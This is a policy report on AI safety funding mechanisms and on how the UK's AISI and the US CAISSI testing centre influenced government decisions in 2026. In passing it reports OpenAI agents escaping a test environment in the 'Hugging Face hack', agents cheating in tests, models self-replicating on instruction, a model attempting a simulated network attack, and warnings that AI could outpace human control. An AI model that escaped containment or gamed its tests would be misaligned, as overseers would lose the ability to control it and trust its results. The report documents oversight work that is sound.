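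4. Ben values more money for X at 5, for Y at 4 and for Z at 2, so X gets another $100,000.

The result is $200,000 for X and $100,000 each for Y and Z. Z gets money although Ana considers it worthless. Averaging the evaluators' values would have given $200,000 each to X and Y and nothing to Z. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says it designed the process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. The process can fund unusual research that a committee would reject, but also projects that most evaluators consider useless or harmful.

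The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since added an artificial evaluator that does use the average, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The evaluator accounted for $3.6 million of recommendations in 2025 and $10.4 million in 2026.

Donors decide how much influence each evaluator has by drawing similar curves for the evaluators, which show how much the donor values giving each one a larger budget. Donors can also adjust the final grants. These choices can matter more than the rest of the process. In 2026 SFF expected to distribute $2 million to $4 million through its Freedom Track, in which three evaluators look for work that counters concentrations of power. The track ended up with $31.2 million, almost half of the round's total.

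Evaluators talk to one another during the process and revise their curves. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been an evaluator four times, says evaluators could game the system to some extent, but other participants would notice (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*).

### Problems in the 2026 round

Applications for the main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and SFF published its recommendations on 30 September. One of the evaluators had already criticised the process in an essay, *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), mainly for its workload, software and delay.

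SFF told evaluators to expect about 30 hours of work, but according to the essay, the compulsory tasks alone took much longer. One task was to look at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and score them all in an hour, which allows about 18 to 24 seconds per application. The software sometimes deleted changes. Evaluators often read AI-written summaries because the applications were so long.

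The essay also questions whether the curves reflected what evaluators thought. One evaluator's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. After an objection, the evaluator raised the limit for some applicants. A participant in the round, possibly the same evaluator, replied that the figure made more sense in context but agreed with the essay as a whole. The algorithm can still allocate money poorly if evaluators do not understand what their curves imply.

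Staff of Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process, disputed some details. They said that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications, and that speculators had already provided faster funding to projects that needed it. They found one note by the essay's author that had reverted to an earlier version and three that had lost text. They confirmed that proposals had risen from about 120 in 2025 to about 200. They argued that a shorter form would save applicants time but attract more low-effort applications.

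The complaint about workload has the best support. Mowshowitz also reported too many applications to keep track of, and has sometimes spent several times the planned 30 hours on a round, though his overall view of SFF was still positive. The effect on grant quality is much harder to measure. The essay estimates that SFF achieves more than half the value a better system could get from the same budget, but this is one evaluator's guess.

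SFC also gave conflicting accounts of who could block a grant. It asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. SFC first told evaluators and speculators that the panel could approve or veto grants, then said that the panel only gave advice and that SFC made the decision (Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026)). Ethan Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, took responsibility for the mistake. He acknowledged that the round had caused confusion and delays, and that SFC had declined to process some grants that evaluators had recommended. The panel also creates a possible conflict of interest, because three of its members, FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation, received SFF recommendations in 2025.

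Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, uses a version of the same method and tries to fix some of these faults. Applicants answer four main questions, and evaluators can ignore subjects they do not know. The platform has no veto, although it can refuse to handle a payment itself. Donors who like the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. In an example from *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), one donor wants to give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, which means $50,000 each if their budgets are equal, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000.

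The platform planned to announce its first recommendations around 23 October 2026. It had not published them by 1 November, although at least one recipient had announced a grant. It hopes to eventually run a round every month.

### AI Forge in the United States

The US government chose a more conventional method for AI Forge, a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to deliberate attacks that America's AI Action Plan called for in July 2025. DARPA and the National Science Foundation developed it with NIST's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A workshop with eight leading AI companies helped to define the research problems, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts AI Forge Program RFI*.

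Universities lead the projects. Each university can submit one proposal of up to five pages per round, so a large university has to choose between its research groups first. A council of government sponsors selects some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. Riverside Research, a non-profit, handles the applications and contracts. The winning teams have 12 months to complete the work and demonstrate the results to the council (GovSignals' *About AI Forge*).

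The first round capped each budget at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. Teams received cloud computing and access to models on top of that, so they did not have to cut hiring to run experiments. Results should normally carry an open-source licence that lets others reuse them, which could make them useful beyond the defence agencies.

Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Foreign researchers without permanent residency can join in other roles, but they need government approval before Pitch Day.

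DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses from universities to the programme's first request for information. In August 2026 the programme's website still listed no active projects or published results, so its value to regulators is unknown. DARPA expects to issue a new call about every six months, and proposals for the second were due on 6 November 2026. Regular calls let unsuccessful teams apply again, but they do not guarantee a second year of funding for projects that are going well.

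### What makes research last

A one-year grant can pay for a new test or a specific experiment, but it is less suitable for maintaining that test as models improve or for following the effects of a rule. If a rule takes two years to go from first draft to enforcement, a one-year project that starts with the draft will end a year before the rule applies. Supporting doctoral students is similarly difficult, because AI Forge teams can spend money on student stipends but a doctorate takes several years.

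Longer grants let organisations offer permanent jobs, which is especially important in AI because institutes must compete with company salaries. Schmidt Sciences is offering $160,000 to each of up to three AI fellows for 2027, but the largest AI companies can pay far more. An institute that can promise only 12 months' pay therefore offers less job security as well as less money. Some people do leave companies for public work, including at AISI, which can offer access to models as well as pay.

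Research groups also need dependable computing power. Computing credits that last a year may be enough to finish one paper but not to repeat its tests on every new model. Nvidia's five-year commitment is unusually long.

The field also has to train new researchers. FAR.AI planned fellowships for more than 20 people a year, with mentors and research projects. SFF recommended $289,000 in 2025 for MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. BlueDot runs courses and gives career grants of up to $200,000 to people moving into the field. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200. In September, Coefficient transferred its own programme for career changers to BlueDot, so BlueDot now handles much of the early support. The Future of Life Institute did not accept applications for its PhD fellowship in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme.

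Training helps only if graduates can find work. The announcement *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that a lot of money is about to reach the field and too few organisations exist to use it. The fund therefore aims to support new ones quickly and tolerate failures. This is a reasonable use of a small fund, but the organisations that succeed will need larger and more patient donors.

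### How funding ends

The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported individuals and small projects since 2017. Until 2024, the older fund gave about $5 million to $6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants. Its public records show only 20 grants, worth $1.2 million, for 2025. In August 2026, its managers announced they were stepping back.

The managers chose to close the fund rather than hand it to a new team because donors had trusted them personally to spend the money, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. They also cited difficulties within their parent organisation over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. The fund still had about $3.7 million. The managers planned to spend roughly $2.8 million on existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and to give $0.9 million to the fund's successor.

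The closure was orderly, and applicants did not simply lose their place in the queue, but the new fund could not inherit the old one's reputation. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that the charity's evaluation of the old fund was not grounds for relying on the new one, because the team and scope had changed. By 1 November the new fund had one full-time employee and had not published any grants. Researchers who need money during such a transition may have to stop work or take another job.

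The Frontier Model Forum's industry-backed AI Safety Fund is ending. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over the fund's management. In the fund's last large round, over 100 proposals competed for grants, and the winners included cybersecurity projects at Morgan State University and the University of Illinois (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*).

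The fund last announced recipients in December 2025 and named none in the first ten months of 2026. It says it will use its remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems. FAR.AI still listed the fund among its main supporters in January 2026, and will probably have to replace that money with funding from another of them.

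## How do British findings reach ministers?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government, so its staff can brief ministers directly as well as publish their results. But they can't force a company to do anything, so AISI's findings lead to action only if a minister, Parliament or a company chooses to respond. In 2026 ministers responded mainly with advice, money and diplomacy, and did not introduce a law on frontier AI.

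### AISI's place in government

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and broke up the department. The government announced on 22 July that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Responsibility for AI strategy and the civil service's use of AI moved with it. Burnham also set up an AI taskforce at the centre of government.

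The change brought AISI closer to the prime minister but spread the rest of AI policy more widely, a result that Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* describes as "centralisation without consolidation". The business department took over emerging technologies and companies' adoption of AI, and the culture department took over the government's AI incubator, as Ball (2026) explains in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, attends Cabinet without being a full member, and Ball questioned how much of this work Narayan would oversee from day to day. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that the government could lose focus and expertise by abolishing DSIT.

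The new arrangement probably helps most with findings about national security, which the Cabinet Office can take straight to the prime minister. Other findings reach the responsible minister less directly. For example, AISI studies whether people become emotionally dependent on chatbots, but the culture department is now responsible for online safety.

Reorganisations also take time. A consultant who works with the government told Ball in July not to expect any progress before September or October. On 30 November, AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT.

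### Staff and research

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). It has access agreements with the major frontier developers. It also publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which testers in other countries use.

Some of UK AISI's leaders came from companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. In mid-2026 Leung was also the prime minister's AI adviser, which gave AISI a direct route to Number 10. Other senior posts have changed hands quickly. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in mid-2026, and Henry de Zoete was director by September. Geoffrey Irving, whom AISI listed as its chief scientist in mid-2026, now leads Resolution,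 the alignment organisation that received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant.

AISI's researchers work on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society. They also test "autonomy skills", such as whether a model can do AI research or copy itself to other computers without help. The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 is their broadest public summary, covering models released between 2022 and October 2025. Some of the largest changes were in what models could do on their own:

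| Type of task | Earlier success rate | Later success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% in early 2024 | 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | 5% in 2023 | 60% in 2025 |

The self-replication result shows what models could do when researchers set them the task, but UK AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

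AISI compared two similar groups of people without scientific training, who wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. One group used frontier models and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Writing feasible instructions is still far from making a weapon, because the person also has to carry them out.

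AISI keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret to prevent misuse, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. It also says its tests may underestimate the most a model can do. In July 2026 it warned that lower-budget tests can understate cyber risk, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI's budget therefore affects how accurate its findings are, as well as how many it can produce.

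### The budget

The government has allocated AISI £240 million for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to DSIT's accounts. That averages £60 million a year, a little over twice the first round of the Alignment Project.

In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million. If AISI receives the new money over the same four years, its average budget will rise to £90 million a year. The increase was part of a package that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out on 24 October, a few days before the Budget. The main items under the heading of AI security were:

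- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for monitoring diseases and developing medical countermeasures;
- £120 million for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards;
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure and businesses;
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" that will use AI agents to improve cyber defences.

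These items add up to £415 million, of which AISI gets 29%. Much of the rest pays for using AI as a defence. The AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, will use AI to detect biological threats, whereas AISI tests whether AI models could help someone create them. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the lab up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice the public money it receives.

Larger totals in the press cover more than AI safety. The figure of more than £700 million in *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) also includes support for British technology companies.

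The Treasury justified the biosecurity spending by citing biological threats in general. AISI's results on virus instructions, published ten months earlier, may have influenced the decision, but the Treasury did not cite them when it announced the laboratory.

### From the Mythos test to a letter to businesses

Ministers cited an AISI finding in April 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an undefended company network.

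On 15 April, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (2026). They wrote that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had previously assessed. They also cited AISI's estimate that frontier model capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before.

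The letter was less precise than AISI's estimate. AISI had measured the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete, which is much narrower than "frontier model capabilities". Its February estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, not four, though the ministers may have rounded it down or used a newer estimate. Over a year, doubling every 4.7 months means roughly a 6-fold increase, while doubling every four months means an 8-fold increase. The difference hardly matters in a letter urging companies to improve their security, but it would matter if officials used the figure to set a legal threshold.

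Kendall and Jarvis asked businesses to:

- discuss cyber risk at board level, and plan and rehearse their response to a serious attack;
- obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, and build its requirements into their supply chains;
- follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre and join its free Early Warning service, which tells organisations about possible attacks on them.

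The ministers acknowledged that the government already recommended these measures against ordinary cyberattacks, so AISI's finding gave businesses a new reason to follow existing advice. This was still useful, since most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as old software and weak passwords. But businesses were free to ignore the letter, and the ministers did not ask them to report what they had done.

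The letter shows that the test influenced ministers, who cited it as evidence that the threat was growing. They might have spoken out without it, since Anthropic had already announced the model and OpenAI had announced an expansion of its own cyber programme the night before the letter. AISI's main contribution was independent confirmation, so ministers did not have to rely on a company's description of its own product.

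The test is much harder to connect to later policy. The ministers mentioned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten the rules for essential services, but the government had introduced it in November 2025, before Mythos was public. They also promised to publish a National Cyber Action Plan "shortly", but in late November the government was planning to publish it on 9 December, almost eight months after the letter. The Mythos result may have influenced the cyber spending in the October Budget, but by then ministers had many other reasons for it.

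AISI could tell the government how dangerous Mythos was, but its test did not restrict the model. Anthropic decided who could use it.

### From the directors' letter to the Manchester Compact

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned the prime minister about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) became public the next day.

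The directors pointed out that AI companies increasingly used AI to build their next models. They concluded that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

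The directors' warning was a different kind of evidence from the Mythos result. AISI can count how often a model completes a simulated attack, but nobody can test the safety of a system that does not exist yet, so the directors had to judge where a trend was heading. Their warning can still be useful, but their uncertainty makes it harder to turn into a rule, which needs to specify what a company must do and when.

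Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. The same day, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on AI that Britain will seek when it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

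1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI benefits the public, for example through science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first guardrail is closest to the directors' main concern. The third would extend the kind of work AISI already does by agreement with companies.

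The letter was not the only influence on Burnham. On 28 November, the day before its date, Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, about what they were seeing in their own research. A cyberattack had also forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offline the previous week. Burnham said that there was evidence of AI involvement, and that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The government's actions therefore have different connections to the letter:

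| Action | Connection to the letter |
|---|---|
| Burnham's warning of a tipping point | Strong. Burnham quoted the letter, though the talks with company leaders also contributed |
| The Manchester Compact | Plausible. It addresses the same risk, but no public evidence shows that the letter prompted it |
| A new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham | Plausible. Burnham announced it the day after the letter |
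| An investigation into the DWP attack and a review of all departments' cyber defences | Weak. The attack prompted them |
| The £120 million increase for AISI | None. The Treasury announced it more than a month earlier |

Officials probably started work before the letter arrived, since they are unlikely to have designed an international agreement and a new Cabinet committee in one day. AISI could still have had considerable influence if its staff had given the same warning in private earlier. The letter may then have put that warning in a form that Burnham could publish. Outsiders can't tell without records of any earlier briefings.

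The compact does not yet require anyone to do anything. Britain hopes to agree it during its 2027 presidency, but will not host the leaders' summit until that November. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He also asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by AISI, which they can decline.

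G20 agreements are political commitments that courts cannot enforce, so even if the G20 agrees, each country would still have to decide whether to put the guardrails into law.

### The argument over an AI bill

The British government used to be more enthusiastic about an AI law. In March 2025 the minister Feryal Clark, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said the government was "clear in its ambition" to bring forward legislation on the most powerful AI systems. That July an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, which are powers given by an Act of Parliament. Clark, in *AI Security Institute* (2025), replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". Baroness Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave much the same answer in October to a question about binding regulatory functions. In December Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*,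 described AISI's role as building an evidence base on the risks.

In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Burnham indicated on 30 November that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government is taking through Parliament, would mainly regulate the organisations that attackers might target. It would make essential services, data centres and IT providers improve their security and report serious attacks within 24 hours. Frontier developers would not have to show AISI a model before releasing it.

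#### The case for statutory powers

AISI has access agreements with the companies whose models it tests, but it still depends on their consent. A company that objected to a test could refuse it, delay it or provide a less capable version of the model. A legal right of access would reduce this risk, especially when a company has strong commercial reasons to avoid scrutiny.

Regulation at the point of use also misses some of the most serious risks. It works well for medical and financial products, because specialist regulators can check how companies use AI. But recursive self-improvement would happen inside an AI company, possibly long before the company sold anything. The government's main argument in 2025 against giving AISI powers therefore does not address the danger that AISI's directors described in 2026.

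Incidents during testing raise a similar problem. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. If companies had a legal duty to report, the government would learn of incidents they might prefer to keep quiet.

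#### The case against statutory powers

AISI may get better access to companies' models because it is not a regulator. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had early access to models because developers respected it (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). Companies may be more open with researchers who help them find weaknesses than with an authority that could punish them for what it finds. If a law replaced cooperation with legal minimums, AISI could learn less.

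The power to block a model would also change AISI's work. Companies would challenge its decisions, and it would need lawyers and inspectors as well as researchers. It might become reluctant to publish uncertain warnings like the one in November, because a company could use any weakness in the evidence against it.

Britain also has limited leverage over foreign companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and they could delay British releases instead of accepting stricter rules. A British law would be hard to apply to research done entirely in California. This is the best argument for seeking international agreement, although ministers could draft a British bill while they negotiate.

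#### Which argument is stronger?

The disagreement is largely about why companies cooperate now. If they cooperate out of trust, compelling them could damage the relationship. But they also get expert testing from AISI, and cooperating may help them avoid stricter regulation. The minister's explanation in the Lords does not show which motive matters most, and the government has an interest in defending its own approach. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Ros Taylor (2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

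Parliament could require developers to provide access to models before release and to report serious incidents, and give a separate regulator the power to investigate and fine them. This would go further than a purely voluntary system, but AISI could remain a scientific adviser without the power to ban models. The access and reporting duties are easier to justify on current evidence than a power to block models, because they would produce information without requiring AISI to decide how much risk is too much. They would have to cover models that companies use internally, or they would miss the risk that the directors raised.

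### Parliament's difficulty in questioning AISI

MPs need information from AISI to judge these arguments, but they have had trouble getting it. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the request "went unconfirmed" until September. AISI then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when the committee's members would be unavailable.

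On 7 September Byrne complained in a letter to de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". Byrne asked for a date in a sitting week and a reply by 15 September, and copied the letter to Narayan.

The delay may have happened because the government was moving AISI between departments that summer and AISI had recently changed its director. But the slow reply held up the work of the committee, which wanted the meeting so that it could finish its inquiry.

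AISI is part of a government department and has no founding Act, so it answers to Parliament mainly through ministers. Ministers can influence when MPs see its advice. Burnham asked AISI to publish the directors' letter on the afternoon of the committee hearing, which probably left the MPs little time to study it before questioning. A law could require AISI to report to Parliament every year and to give evidence when a committee asks, even if it gave AISI no powers over companies.

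## Why has the US testing centre had little say in federal decisions?

The US testing centre, CAISSI, does similar work to Britain's AISI, and neither can force a company to do anything. British ministers have cited AISI's findings in letters and speeches, but in 2026 the White House made its biggest decisions about frontier models with little apparent input from CAISSI. This is probably because President Donald Trump put security agencies in charge of the most sensitive testing, while a handful of senior officials decided what to do about particular models. CAISSI is also small and has no founding law or permanent director, but these weaknesses probably matter less, since AISI has no founding law either and has also changed directors.

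### What the centre does

CAISSI is part of NIST, the federal standards agency in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and CAISI until autumn 2026.

According to NIST, the centre leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. It also examines foreign models for backdoors and helps other departments and the intelligence agencies develop tests. The limit to unclassified work mattered in June 2026, when Trump ordered a classified testing process and put other agencies in charge of it.

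The centre can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. These agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Trump administration's policies, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without giving a reason. Testing continued, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, a news site whose main funder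 is Coefficient Giving.

Before the summer of 2026, the centre mostly published evaluations of Chinese models and guidance on testing methods. It evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek twice, in September 2025 and May 2026. Its guidance covered the statistics of model evaluations and how AI agents cheat in tests. The centre also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI during procurement. This gives the centre a modest route to influence, because the government can decline to buy a model even if it has no legal power to keep that model off the market.

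### The budget

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. The loan covers two years, so counting half of it brings the centre's total for the year to about $15 million.

Comparisons with Britain depend on whether they include the loan. Transformer includes it, for an American budget of $15 million, and puts AISI's budget at almost six times that. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, uses the $10 million figure and puts AISI's budget at about eight times the American one. These ratios imply similar budgets for AISI, a little under $90 million and about $80 million, so the loan mainly explains the difference between them. Both AISI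 figures seem too low to include the extra £120 million that the British Treasury announced for it in October.

AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer. CAISI's staff are well regarded and include Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, but a smaller team can run fewer tests.

#### Proposals for more money

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill from Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in late June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

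The full $20 million would be twice the 2026 appropriation but only a third more than the centre's total funding including the loan. Obernolte himself called it "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million and removing a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. That ceiling was then $20 million.

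The $100 million figure comes from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft lost the support of most Democrats because it would also override many state AI laws. By the summer of 2026 it had little chance of passing in that Congress.

A law establishing the centre would make it harder for an administration to abolish it or change its job. But Obernolte's bill would not require officials or companies to act on the centre's test results. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Some members of Congress have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. The Department of Energy has national security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on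 supercomputing.

### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre. Within days Burns was no longer in the post, and Chris Fall took over.

Accounts of the decision to choose Fall over Burns differ. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department picked Fall while Burns was still completing the hiring process. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

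Both accounts could be true if the White House pressed the department to change its mind. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, it had designated the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

Burns had also worked for OpenAI, and the reports do not mention that as an objection, even though there can be good reasons to worry about a tester who used to work for a company whose models the centre tests. Much of the relevant expertise is inside AI companies, and AISI has recruited heavily from them. If the White House rules out people from companies it dislikes, the centre will have fewer qualified candidates.

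### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security. The text, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process for models with advanced cyber capabilities:

1. Agencies develop classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
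2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead this work. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISSI. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control.

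An earlier draft reportedly allowed a 90-day review. A longer period would give agencies more time to find problems, but it would delay releases and might discourage companies from taking part. The Congressional Research Service warned that developers could decline to participate, that the definition of a covered model could be too narrow and that the review could be too short. It also pointed out that the order came with no new money.

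The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House briefed companies on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House did not publish the framework, a decision a critic calls "baffling" in the headline of *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A developer that was not at the briefing would have to decide whether to join the scheme without having read its terms. Transformer mentions reports that CAISSI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, so it may still do much of the testing.

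### The halt to public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The officials worried that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The centre could keep testing models and share the results within government, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report.

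Some officials objected that the order assigned a new group work that the centre was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre the week before. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, responded that "numerous agencies" were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

A reasonable argument for secrecy is that a detailed report on a dangerous model could tell attackers which model to use and which methods work. The NSA also has more experience than NIST in handling such information. But a government can withhold the dangerous details and still publish the main result, as AISI does when it keeps its most sensitive tasks secret.

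The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He accepted the security concerns and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the administration to let the NSA and the centre work together and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued mainly that published tests help American researchers and companies. He also pointed to the centre's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

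#### What the centre still published

The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", but this is too broad. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes at least three assessments of Chinese models after the June instruction, as well as guidance on preparing for incidents during testing. The assessments were:

- Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that it was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model about six months older.
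- Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, also in July, in a joint study with AISI.
- Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in August.

The Kimi K3 study used the 32-step simulated attack that no model had completed until Mythos Preview did in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. So about three months after AISI reported the first success, a model that Moonshot planned to offer for download could sometimes attack a small, poorly defended network without human help, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

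These reports were useful to defenders, and their publication suggests that the government did not consider all public information about cyber capabilities too dangerous. The Kimi K3 study even gave success rates for the two best closed-weight models (ones that the public can use but not download), which completed the attack in six and seven out of ten attempts. The case for warning people is stronger when anyone can download a model, because nobody can then withdraw it. But the administration also has a commercial reason to publicise the weaknesses of Chinese models and keep quiet about American ones. If the centre publishes only the Chinese results, outsiders cannot tell which reason matters more.

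### The export controls on Anthropic

On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models. Two days later, Anthropic announced that it had received a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had imposed export controls on the company.

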